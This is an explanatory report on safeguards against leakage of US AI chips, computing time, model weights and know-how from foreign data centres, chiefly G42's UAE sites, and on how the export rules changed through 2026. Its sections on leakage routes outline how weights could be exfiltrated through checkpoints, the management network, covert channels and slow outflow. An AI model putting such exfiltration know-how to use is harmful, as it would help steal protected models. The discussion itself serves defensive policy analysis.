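# Safeguards against technology leakage in foreign AI data centres

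## What can leak from an AI data centre abroad, and by what routes?

An AI data centre houses specialised chips on which companies train AI models and run them for customers. The most advanced chips are American designs, and the United States controls where they may go. It lets some foreign data centres have them on condition that the technology does not reach China or other barred users. In return, the data centres' operators promise to keep out certain people and equipment, and to have access to their sites tested repeatedly. Leakage means protected technology (chips, computing time, AI models or know-how) reaching people who have no permission to use it. Diversion, a narrower term, means moving chips or servers from their approved place or user to a barred one.

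The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the export controls. A company often needs an export licence to ship a controlled item. The licence allows it to send the item to a named recipient, usually with conditions. BIS's Country Group D:5 lists the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and its Entity List names organisations that may not receive controlled items without a licence. BIS can also vet a data centre operator in advance and make it a validated end user (VEU), after which shipments to it need no separate licence.

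BIS issued its public requirements for VEUs, here called the 2025 security guidelines, in January 2025. They were still in the export regulations in August 2026, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*. They do not automatically cover every foreign site with American chips. Chavez (2025), in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, found no public report of VEU status for the large projects in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which receive chips under individual licences. BIS does not publish those licences, so the guidelines are a good place to see what it thinks such a site should do.

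### What stands in the building, and who answers for it

Most of the money in an AI data centre goes into the chips, which are housed in servers mounted in racks. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) adds proprietary software, training data and model weights as targets for theft. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

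Network equipment connects all of this. One network carries the heavy traffic between chips during training. Another, the management network, lets staff restart, update and repair machines remotely. It deserves more attention than it usually gets, because an attacker who takes it over can spread across a whole cluster, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) points out.

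Several companies may share a data centre under an arrangement called colocation, in which each rents racks and all use the same electricity, cooling and network connections. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, put colocation at more than 90 percent of public data centres worldwide and about a fifth of global computing capacity. Landlords rarely advertise who their tenants are, so an American company can unknowingly rent racks next to a Chinese company's.

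Five parties are involved in such a site. The chip maker, usually Nvidia, sells the hardware. The operator runs the data centre, and tenants rent computing time in it. The host government makes the local law and, Brookings warns, may have powers to compel companies to disclose data or change how they operate. BIS decides whether the chips may be exported to the site, and can ask to see records and inspect. These roles overlap in practice. In the UAE, Microsoft runs its own cloud service inside buildings that an Emirati company, G42, owns and operates, so both companies are operators.

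G42 is an Abu Dhabi AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. Microsoft bought a minority stake in it for $1.5 billion in April 2024 and took a board seat, after G42 had started to shed its earlier ties to Chinese firms. That September the US government approved exports of advanced chips to a site that Microsoft runs in the UAE, according to Chavez. In May 2025 the two countries' presidents unveiled a far larger project, a 5-gigawatt UAE–US AI campus led by G42, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Zanon (2026) estimates in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that at full size the campus could draw as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand. The first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster priced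 at $30 billion, with OpenAI as its anchor tenant and co-operator, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Notes from the UAE* (2025). Two buildings for the first 200 megawatts, or 4 percent of the campus's planned capacity, are now complete, Nagraj (2026) reported on 8 December in *UAE–US AI Campus*. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* adds that commissioning, the trial running before regular service, is beginning. Anonymous sources in The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) expect the later phases to be spread across several locations, which would mean more places to guard and inspect.

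### Chips, computing time, weights and know-how

Chips leak when someone carries them out of the data centre, or when a buyer orders servers for an approved site and they are shipped elsewhere. Brookings notes that Nvidia's H100 and H200 are portable enough to smuggle as standalone chips, while the Cerebras WSE-3, a single processor as large as a silicon wafer, is much harder to steal. The host state could also seize the chips, and BIS wants a VEU to have procedures against that.

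An honest owner would notice the loss quickly, since a missing server stops responding. Under guidelines from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a validated end user (VEU) must also report its chips site by site every February and August, including those it has lost, scrapped or resold, and must report a theft in transit within 30 days. But BIS gets these figures from the operator, so if the operator or its buyer is behind the diversion, BIS will not know where the chips went. Someone then has to count the chips on site, and smugglers in Southeast Asia have shown that such a count can go wrong.

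Computing time can leak through remote access, meaning use of a data centre's chips over a network, even if every chip stays where it is. *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies this as a difference from older kinds of technology transfer, because the wrong user can get the computing power even when the hardware is secure. A barred company would need a front company, a firm in a permitted country that hides the real customer. The front company signs a contract, pays the bills and passes on the login details. The barred company then uploads its data, trains its model on the rented chips and downloads the finished weights.

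An inspector who visited while this was happening would find the right number of chips in the right racks, and the operator would see a paying customer. The operator might become suspicious if it checked where the logins came from, who was behind the payments, or how much training a supposedly small firm was doing, but the money it earns from the contract weakens its incentive to check. Closing the account ends the leak, which isn't possible with smuggled chips, but the customer keeps whatever it has already trained.

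Renting chips to foreigners is also ordinary business, which makes leakage hard to police. Under its 2025 guidelines, BIS restricts the training of the most advanced models for customers from outside a list of trusted countries, but it does not generally forbid renting out chips for inference, which means running an existing model. The same contract can therefore be trade or leakage, depending on who the customer really is and what they do with the chips. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their customers' identities, much as banks do. Shah and Feldman describe that effort as effectively dead.

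Unlike chips, model weights can be stolen by copying, which leaves the original in place. RAND, an American research institute, chose to protect weights first because they are the product of a developer's spending on data, algorithms and computing power, and an attacker who has them can use the finished model almost without restraint. Smuggled chips provide only the capacity to do some of the work of developing such a model.

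An attacker can break in over the network or work with an insider. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists three ways to get the files out: the main network, the management network, or a covert channel not meant to carry data. An insider may have an easier time. Long training runs regularly save checkpoints so that work can resume after a fault. Each checkpoint is a portable copy of the model at that stage, so someone with access to the checkpoint storage can copy the model without touching the running system. A person with no login can still help an attacker by swapping a component or planting a device, and Shah and Feldman observe that short-term local contractors often do the routine maintenance.

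The weights of a leading model take up terabytes (a terabyte is a trillion bytes), so nobody can memorise them and they are harder to smuggle out quietly than a document. Their size protects them mainly where somebody measures and limits outgoing data. BIS has operators work out how fast data may leave through each interface that touches the weights, cap the flow at that rate, and allow only narrow, well-defined access wherever a full copy could still get out within six months. A terabyte can leave in six months at about 63 kilobytes a second, which is less than an ordinary video call uses and a tiny share of a large data centre's traffic.

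The owner of stolen technology may well not notice the theft, because the owner is normally an AI developer renting space in the data centre, and the break-in may happen in systems that the operator looks after. Monitoring tools from ordinary corporate networks may not cope with the data volumes of AI training, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. IAPS points to Chinese state hacking groups that stayed inside critical American networks for months or even years before anyone found them. Those networks were not AI data centres, but a new data centre with new staff would probably not do much better. The report behind TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* claims that neither existing data centres nor the AI labs could stop a state-level attacker from stealing weights, though this sweeping claim rests partly on conversations with insiders.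 IAPS, with input from 21 security experts, reached a similar view of the sites now under construction. Both findings are expert judgements about what an attacker could do rather than counts of actual thefts.

Know-how is the vaguest of the four. It includes how to power, cool and wire tens of thousands of chips, how to keep a training run going when parts fail every day, and the training methods themselves. An intruder can copy what is written down, but the rest is in people's heads. IAPS notes that a person can repeat ideas aloud but can't memorise weights, which are too large. The owner would rarely notice a leak, because an engineer who takes a job with a competitor two years later has done nothing unusual, and no log records what that engineer explains to new colleagues. BIS puts proprietary techniques for advanced training in the same high security category as weights, but that wording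 fits the practical craft of building and running a cluster less well. CSIS mentions know-how among the worries of some US lawmakers. It is hard to say how much a rival would gain from it.

### Which measure is meant for which route

Operators and BIS have five main measures against these routes. A personnel ban keeps out people with certain ties, such as former employees of the Chinese military or of a company on the Entity List. An equipment ban keeps out certain hardware, especially advanced chips and network gear from Chinese makers. An access test, or penetration test, is an authorised attempt to get past a site's physical or digital defences. Hardware inspection covers chip counts, audits and end-use checks, in which US officials visit to confirm that exported items are where they should be and that the recipient uses them as promised. Remote-use control means checking customers, logging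 what they do and limiting what can flow out. Chavez reported in 2025 that the expected licence conditions for the UAE included bans on Chinese technology and personnel, along with logging, audits and a US right to inspect.

The two bans and the access test are the easiest promises to explain to the public, and they mostly protect the building. A front company can log in remotely with valid details, without sending anyone to the site or installing anything there. A site could therefore comply with both bans, pass every access test and still sell months of computing time to a barred customer. The three measures also do very little to stop an operator from shipping its own servers away, since the people moving them are authorised to be on site. They do more against spies and hackers, but still leave gaps.

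| Route | What leaks | Measure meant to block it | What the personnel ban, equipment ban and access test leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider gets in and carries hardware out | Chips | Access test; inspection of hardware | Little, if the operator repairs the weaknesses that testers find |
| The operator or buyer moves servers away, or a shipment never arrives | Chips | Inspection of hardware | Nearly everything |
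| A front company rents chips over the network | Computing time | Control of remote use | Everything |
| A hacker breaks in over the network | Weights, tenants' data, written know-how | Control of remote use; access test, where it includes digital attacks | Stolen logins, and new flaws in permitted equipment and software |
| A supplier hides a back door in equipment | Weights, tenants' data | Equipment ban | Tampering with goods from permitted makers |
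| An insider copies files or plants a device | Weights, tenants' data | Personnel ban; control of remote use, through limits on outflow | Staff and contractors with clean records who work for someone else |
| Staff leave with what they have learned | Know-how | Personnel ban | Whatever approved staff later pass on |

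## Which rules and agreements require the safeguards, and which are in force?

Most of the promises about the UAE's data centres are in licences and contracts that outsiders cannot read. BIS's most detailed public list of safeguards, the 2025 security guidelines, has probably never bound any data centre. Since July 2026, G42 has been able to receive American AI chips without a licence. The rules and agreements are easiest to follow in chronological order, because several later ones cancelled or replaced parts of earlier ones.

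### The licence requirement of 2023

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) widened the chip controls BIS had introduced a year earlier. From 17 November 2023, exporters needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to countries in three BIS groups. One of these, D:4, covers countries that raise concerns about missile technology, and included the UAE. Exporters also needed a licence to supply any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in Macau or a Group D:5 country such as China. This applied wherever the company operated, so the requirement covers a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Frankfurt.

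The requirement applies to anyone who exports the chips, sends them on to another country or transfers them to someone else in the same country. G42 would need permission to pass chips to someone else in Abu Dhabi, just as Nvidia needed it to ship them there. The text is public. Breaching the requirement is an offence under US export law, punishable by fines and, for wilful violations, up to 20 years in prison.

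But the requirement only obliges a company to ask BIS for permission. It contains no security standard; BIS writes the safeguards into each licence as conditions.

### Microsoft's agreement with G42

When Microsoft invested in G42 in April 2024, the two companies signed a security agreement, which they described as binding and backed by assurances to the American and Emirati governments. They have not published it. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Reuters the following month that Microsoft could impose financial penalties on G42 for a breach and enforce them through arbitration in London, without having to sue in the UAE's courts.

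The agreement is a contract, so it doesn't lapse when BIS changes its rules. But the company that would have to enforce it has invested in G42 and has a seat on its board. Nobody outside the two companies and the two governments can check what counts as a breach.

### Validated end users and the 2025 guidelines

BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened the VEU programme to data centres in October 2024. BIS had run the programme for other kinds of companies since 2007, according to Nixon Peabody's *New Data Center Validated End User Authorization* (2024).

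BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* sets out what the application must include. The operator must describe the security of every location that will house controlled items, its rules for staff access, its plan for limiting Chinese equipment, and any ties it has to Chinese military or government bodies. It must also agree to on-site reviews by US officials. An operator that wants approval for a single country normally also has to list its current and potential customers and explain how it can verify that the chips are still there. For example, BIS suggests timing how long signals take to travel between the chips and secure servers nearby.

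Under BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, the Departments of State, Defense, Energy and Commerce must then agree unanimously to approve an operator, but a majority of them can remove one. Any one department can therefore block an applicant. BIS later left this safeguard out of the UAE's special arrangement.

BIS issued the security guidelines three months after the programme, in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule divided data centre VEUs into universal and national ones. A universal VEU could build in many countries. One from a trusted country, including the United States, could place no more than 25 percent of its AI computing power outside the trusted countries, and no more than 7 percent in any single country outside that group. An American company also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United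 States. A national VEU could build only in the country BIS approved, and its government needed an arrangement with the US government.

The guidelines are public, but they bind only operators that hold VEU status. If an operator breaks them, BIS can revoke its status, refuse it chips or licences, and seek other penalties under US law, according to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile.

Probably no operator has ever been in that position. A company holds VEU status only if BIS names it in a public list, Supplement No. 7, and Nixon Peabody found no data centre on that list in October 2024. BIS did prepare for approvals by creating codes for exporters to use when declaring shipments to either type of VEU, as *New BIS License Types C76* explains. Yet no approval seems to have been made public since, in the UAE or elsewhere.

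There was also little reason to apply for VEU status. Its main benefit is not needing individual licences, and BIS has never required those for shipments to most of the world. BIS did require them for the UAE, but it dealt with companies there one by one.

### The withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule

Under the Diffusion Rule, exporters would have needed a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere in the world. BIS also created a new control on the weights of the most advanced closed AI models, whose developers keep the weights private. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to begin complying, BIS announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule. It left the text in the regulations, so the guidelines' presence there in August 2026 does not show that BIS was applying them.

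BIS's press release may not have cancelled the Diffusion Rule. A year later, the Government Accountability Office, the audit office of the US Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the announcement was itself a rule, which BIS should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) went further and argued that the Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect. For about eighteen months, companies faced a published regulation that BIS refused to enforce. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, told Congress on 14 July 2026 that the administration no longer planned to replace the Diffusion Rule.

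BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), ending the uncertainty over the rule's status. It added that the rule "has never been enforced". BIS has not explicitly said that nobody had to follow the guidelines, and this statement is about the closest it has come.

BIS introduced the guidelines in the Diffusion Rule and may have removed them with it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS removed most but not all of the rule, and BIS did amend the part of the regulations that contained the guidelines. Even if the guidelines remain in the regulations, some of their most important paragraphs no longer work as written, because they define the models whose weights need special protection by a classification number, 4E091, that BIS abolished in November.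 The October 2024 VEU programme is older than the Diffusion Rule, so it doesn't depend on that rule in the same way.

The same deletion ended the dedicated export control on model weights, which BIS had never enforced. An AI developer that runs its best model in Abu Dhabi now protects the weights mainly by choice or because a contract requires it to.

### Licences with secret conditions

In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved chip exports to G42 and to Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The department made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which it did not publish.

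Licence conditions like these could be the strongest safeguards, because BIS can tailor them to a site, ask for more than the guidelines do and, if the recipient breaks them, stop further shipments or bring a case. They bind the exporter that holds the licence and the recipients that have agreed to them. But outsiders can't tell whether BIS asked for more than the guidelines do or for much less, so they can't judge later whether G42 or Humain has complied.

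G42 responded to the American demands with its Regulated Technology Environment, a compliance framework for US chips. Morgan Lewis does not name G42 but says that certain UAE companies have built such frameworks to meet American requirements on physical security, cybersecurity and diversion. It expects these frameworks to influence what Washington requires of other firms in the region. G42 has published only general descriptions of its framework, not a full set of rules that could be compared with what happens on site.

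The framework is company policy, so G42 can discipline an employee or drop a contractor who violates it, but can also change the policy itself. Anyone else would have a right to object only if a licence condition or contract required G42 to keep the framework in place, and those documents are secret too.

### The UAE rule of July 2026

On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, which gets the most favourable treatment. It also removed the UAE from D:3, which covers chemical and biological weapons concerns, and D:4, which covers missile concerns (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*).

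Moving the UAE out of D:4 would by itself have freed the whole country from the chip licence requirement, as BIS was then enforcing it. BIS avoided that by writing in a separate requirement for the UAE. Advanced chips still need a licence there unless the final recipient and every end user are on a new list of approved entities, which has three parts:

- **UAE government agencies**, including the Ministry of Defence and the armed forces. State-owned companies, contractors and recipients of government grants do not qualify.
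- **G42 and Core42**, G42's cloud computing subsidiary.
- **Eight American companies and their subsidiaries**: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

The government agencies and the American companies also qualify for Strategic Trade Authorization, an exception that lets them receive many other sensitive goods without individual licences, including thermal imaging cameras for guarding a data centre. G42 and Core42 can receive only the chips without individual licences. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, is not on the list and still needs licences, though BIS wrote that it intends to review applications involving MGX favourably.

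BIS left the address column blank for G42 and Core42, so the approval applies to the companies rather than to a particular building. A VEU applicant, by contrast, has to describe the security of each location. This difference matters more if the later phases of the campus are spread across the country.

Other companies can apply to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS then tells the applicant within five days. BIS says the decision will depend on US security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's ability to comply and its record. Thirty days is a short time to investigate the ownership, customers and staff of a large data centre company. The Defense and Energy departments, each of which could block a VEU, have no vote on these applications.

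G42's and Core42's approval expires automatically on 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. BIS explains the date in its introduction to the rule, saying that the two must apply to keep their status if they fail to "become U.S. companies" by then. As Morgan Lewis points out, BIS doesn't define the phrase. It could mean moving a headquarters, registering a new parent company or selling a majority stake to Americans, and these would affect security very differently. The legal text contains only the expiry date, so on a strict reading the approval ends even if G42 becomes a U.S. company, unless BIS acts.

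### Do the earlier security conditions still apply?

Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reported that the listed companies no longer need licences for AI chips and servers. The earlier security conditions are largely gone for new shipments, and probably gone for most of the old ones.

Nvidia can now ship chips to G42 without a licence, so there are no licence conditions that could require safeguards. BIS could have attached security requirements to the list itself, but it did not do so for any entry. The rule does not oblige G42 to ban former employees of Chinese companies, keep out Chinese network equipment or pay for penetration tests. BIS does mention that it keeps an export control officer in the UAE and works with the local authorities against diversion, which is useful but places no duty on the operator.

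It is less clear whether the conditions on chips delivered under the older licences still apply, because BIS neither cancelled nor confirmed them in the July rule. Section 750.7(i) of the export regulations frees exporters, and foreign recipients who agreed to licence conditions, from those conditions once the same goods can be shipped without a licence. On a plain reading, G42 is no longer bound by the conditions on the chips it received before July, as long as every end user of those chips is on the approved list. If any end user is not, a shipment would still need a licence and the conditions should still hold.

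The clause has no provision for reinstating conditions, so it is unclear what would happen to G42's existing chips if its approval expired in April 2027. The licences might settle this, but they are not public. BIS made no such list for Saudi Arabia, where advanced chips still need a licence, so the conditions on Humain's chips remain in force.

G42 may keep doing everything it promised, because its agreement with Microsoft does not depend on a licence and it will presumably want a clean record when it asks BIS for an extension. The April deadline may well be Washington's best remaining leverage over the company, but it does not legally require G42 to test doors or vet technicians.

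### What the approved companies still may not do

Being on the list doesn't exempt a company from Part 744 of the export regulations, which contains BIS's rules on forbidden uses and users. For example, G42 cannot pass its chips to an organisation on the Entity List or to a Chinese military user without a licence. It also cannot pass them to an unlisted company in the UAE without one, because the UAE's licence requirement still covers that transfer. Morgan Lewis adds that companies are still banned from helping with someone else's violation and from dealing in goods that they know are involved in a violation. In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability, so a company can't protect itself by not asking.

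Companies with a Chinese parent also still need a licence for the chips in every country outside the United States. BIS had moved this ownership test, which dates from 2023, into the text of the Diffusion Rule, so when BIS dropped that rule, exporters asked whether the test still applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirms that it does. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (Wise, 2026) advises exporters to trace who ultimately owns each customer, wherever that customer operates.

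BIS said that "until further notice" the guidance does not require genuine data centre operators to stop using, storing or servicing chips they already had, as long as their activities otherwise follow the rules.

These rules governed who received the hardware. BIS had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). So until November 2026, a Chinese company needed a licence to buy a rack of advanced chips in Abu Dhabi but could legally rent one, unless another restriction or a licence condition prohibited it.

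### The remote access rule of November 2026

BIS narrowed that gap on 19 November 2026, in the same rule that rescinded the Diffusion Rule (BIS, 2026). An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a significant volume of computing power to companies that are headquartered or have an ultimate parent in China, another Group D:5 country or Macau. Chip sellers and data centres must investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. This is a considerable change, because the identity checks that the Commerce Department proposed for American cloud companies in 2024 never took effect.

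The limit is 12 million points of total processing performance, BIS's measure of a chip's speed, added up across all the chips involved. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them. That is a small part of a 200-megawatt site, but still a useful amount of computing power. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS combines the use across data centres that are linked and work as one, so a customer could stay under the limit by renting smaller amounts at several unconnected sites.

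The rule also applies if an operator starts serving Chinese companies above the limit after the chips have arrived. The owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer then needs a licence. Operators that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain one or "face future export restrictions". BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products for shoppers or videos for viewers.

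The new control is in Part 744, so it also applies to the companies on the UAE list. It is now the clearest public limit on what G42 may do with its chips. Like the rest of Part 744, it covers customers and uses, and doesn't require operators to guard their doors, test their defences or inspect their network equipment.

In the same rule, BIS added a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it sees a higher risk of diversion there. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower standing in the export control system, which gives host governments a reason to enforce the controls. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and may still change details.

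Two bills in Congress address the same gaps. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would extend the export control statute to cover remote use of controlled chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location. BIS can amend or withdraw its November rule much more easily than Congress could repeal a statute, as the short life of the Diffusion Rule shows.

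| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who can read it | What can follow a breach | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence requirement of 2023 | Anyone who exports or passes on advanced chips | Everyone | Fines, prison | In force for Chinese-owned companies everywhere and for shipments to certain countries |
| Microsoft–G42 agreement, April 2024 | Microsoft and G42 | The two companies and the two governments | Financial penalties through arbitration | No announced end |
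| VEU programme for data centres, October 2024 | Approved operators; none publicly known | Everyone | Loss of VEU status | Apparently unused |
| 2025 security guidelines | Approved operators; none publicly known | Everyone | Loss of VEU status, refusal of chips or licences | Apparently never applied; may have been deleted in November 2026 |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Nobody | Everyone | Nothing | Rescinded on 19 November 2026 |
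| G42's licence conditions, November 2025 | G42 and its suppliers | The parties and the US government | Loss of licences, fines | Probably lapsed where all end users are on the UAE list |
| Humain's licence conditions, November 2025 | Humain and its suppliers | The parties and the US government | Loss of licences, fines | In force |
| Regulated Technology Environment | G42's staff and contractors | G42; the public has general descriptions | Whatever G42 decides | Company policy |
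| UAE rule, July 2026 | Anyone who sends or passes on advanced chips in the UAE | Everyone | Fines, prison | In force; approval of G42 and Core42 ends on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts |
| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Chip exporters and data centre operators worldwide | Everyone | Fines, prison, future export restrictions | In force; existing services have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence |

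## Whom do the personnel bans exclude, and how much risk do they remove?

At least three rules make up what articles about the UAE's AI data centres often call a ban on Chinese personnel, and they exclude different people. G42's company policy depends on citizenship. The export licence that Microsoft received in 2024 depended on where people were and whom they worked for. Paragraph 18 of the 2025 security guidelines depends mainly on past employers.

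### Citizenship, location and work history

Semafor (2024) first reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that G42 bars Chinese nationals from working at its data centres and screens all workers, customers and visitors. A year later, while G42 was trying to get more Nvidia chips, Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) gave the same description, based largely on information from the company and Semafor's earlier reporting. G42 has not published the policy, so outsiders can't tell whether the ban covers Chinese visitors or Chinese citizens who service the systems remotely. Nobody has published an independent check of the staff lists either.

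The conditions in Microsoft's licence are known only from unnamed sources in Axios' *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal*. Microsoft had to keep out personnel "from Group D:5 countries" and anyone on the Entity List. According to the sources, this covered people physically in China, the Chinese government, and staff of any organisation headquartered in China. One source said it also covered people under US Treasury sanctions. The licence also prohibited using the site or its chips to train models for people from Group D:5 countries, which restricts tenants rather than staff.

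If the sources are right, Chinese citizenship alone did not exclude anyone. This is uncertain because the licence is secret and the phrase "from Group D:5 countries" could also refer to citizenship. The rule about people in China makes sense only if "access" included logging in remotely, because people in China cannot physically enter a building in Abu Dhabi.

Under paragraph 18 of BIS's public *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*, the operator must have a plan for vetting everyone who can enter the site or use its systems. The operator should not give unescorted access to anyone who has worked for the government, military or an intelligence service of a Group D:5 country or Macau, or for an organisation on the Entity List or a US sanctions list. People who have worked for any other company headquartered in a Group D:5 country or Macau need extra vetting to find out whether they still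 have ties or obligations that might lead them to act for such a company.

Paragraph 18 doesn't mention citizenship, but in paragraph 13 BIS lists owners' and senior managers' links to Chinese nationals among the possible counterintelligence concerns.

Six invented people show how far apart the rules are.

| Person | G42's policy | Microsoft's 2024 licence, as reported | Paragraph 18, for unescorted access |
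|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen who has lived in Abu Dhabi for 20 years and worked only for Emirati firms | Out | In | In after ordinary vetting |
| Emirati who once worked for Huawei | In after screening | In | Out |
| Canadian born in China who has worked only in Toronto | In after screening | In | In after ordinary vetting |
| Chinese engineer at an American company who logs in from Shanghai | Unclear | Out | No automatic exclusion; the operator must have a plan for vetting |
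| Malaysian technician who works for a cooling company based in Shenzhen | In after screening | Out | In after extra vetting |
| American technician with large gambling debts and no ties to China | In after screening | In | In after ordinary vetting |

None of the six is excluded under all three rules. Paragraph 18 excludes the Emirati who worked for Huawei, because Huawei is on the Entity List. BIS set no time limit and made no exception for junior posts, so the exclusion applies even if the job was selling phones in Dubai fifteen years ago. G42's policy has the opposite result, admitting the Emirati but excluding the Chinese citizen who has never worked for a Chinese company.

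The Canadian passes all three rules. China does not recognise dual citizenship, so a Chinese citizen who becomes Canadian normally loses Chinese citizenship, but their parents may still live in Chengdu. BIS's extra vetting of ties would miss this, because it applies only to people who have worked for a Chinese company. An operator that applied all three rules would exclude four of the six people and still admit the Canadian and the indebted American.

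G42's policy may be the only one of the three bans that excludes anyone today, because Microsoft's licence conditions have probably largely lapsed and BIS has probably never applied paragraph 18.

### Screening and watching insiders

Screening means checking, before people get a badge or a login, who they are, where they have worked, whether they are on a sanctions list, and whom they might be indebted to. It depends on records, and an employer in Abu Dhabi may have no good way to confirm what someone did in Chengdu ten years ago.

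Even thorough screening can miss people who become disloyal later. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2017) uses a US Defense Department database to study 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences. Of the 67 who began in 1990 or later, 37 held a security clearance when they started, so they had already passed a government background check. Half of the 67 were at least 40 years old. Many of those with clearances were probably honest when the government vetted them.

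An insider-threat programme is meant to deal with this by monitoring staff after they are hired. Under paragraph 18, a VEU must have one that follows guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. In practice, the operator logs who opens and copies files, gives staff a way to report concerns, and has a team that decides how to respond to warning signs such as sudden wealth, debt or a grievance. Semafor reports that G42 monitors its data centres in real time for anomalies.

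The case of Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who worked as a software engineer at Google, shows how much a technically strong company can miss. *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (VOA Chinese, 2026) describes trial evidence that he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential AI material from Google's network to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. While still at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, then founded his own AI company. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023 he downloaded the files to his own computer and resigned less than two weeks later.

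A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and trade-secret theft in January 2026. In August a judge threw out part of the conviction, Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. The judge upheld the theft convictions but acquitted Ding of espionage. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and found too little evidence that Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing.

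Ding's case favours a citizenship rule. G42's policy would have kept him out of its data centres, whereas paragraph 18 would have done so only if he had worked for a Chinese employer before joining Google. A condition like the one in Microsoft's licence would have covered him once he was also working for a Chinese company, but he kept that work secret.

### Microsoft's digital escorts

The exclusions in paragraph 18 apply only to unescorted access. An escort is an authorised person who accompanies someone without full access and steps in if they do something they shouldn't. A former Chinese army engineer could therefore enter the server hall with an escort if the operator's vetting plan allowed it.

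The best evidence on how escorting works in practice comes from the US military's cloud. ProPublica (2025), an American investigative newsroom, revealed that Microsoft was using engineers in China to service Defense Department systems. The department requires people who handle its sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents. Microsoft formally met this requirement by using "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who supervised the foreign engineers' work. ProPublica found that the practice lasted nearly a decade.

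The escorts were often former soldiers whom Microsoft or a staffing company had chosen for their clearances. Many knew far less about the systems than the engineers they supervised. Such an escort can notice someone removing a server, but may not recognise a harmful command in a long script. Microsoft says it trained its escorts to protect sensitive data, monitored the sessions closely and had other layers of security. ProPublica reported that the arrangement left systems seriously exposed to spying and hacking, but did not report a known theft.

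Officials had approved the arrangement, apparently without understanding it. Microsoft's 125-page security plan of February 2025 mentioned escorted access about two-thirds of the way through. According to ProPublica, it did not mention that the people under escort included foreigners working abroad, let alone in China. John Sherman, a former chief information officer of the Defense Department, had not heard of digital escorts and blamed the failure partly on "not asking the perfect question to the vendor".

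Microsoft hired and paid Kratos, the outside assessor that was supposed to check its security. Microsoft says it demonstrated the escort process to Kratos, though not directly to federal officials. Kratos strongly denies that its clients pay for the result they want. BIS's 2025 guidelines would have relied on the same kind of assessor, by requiring a VEU to get a yearly certificate from a firm accredited by the US government's cloud security programme.

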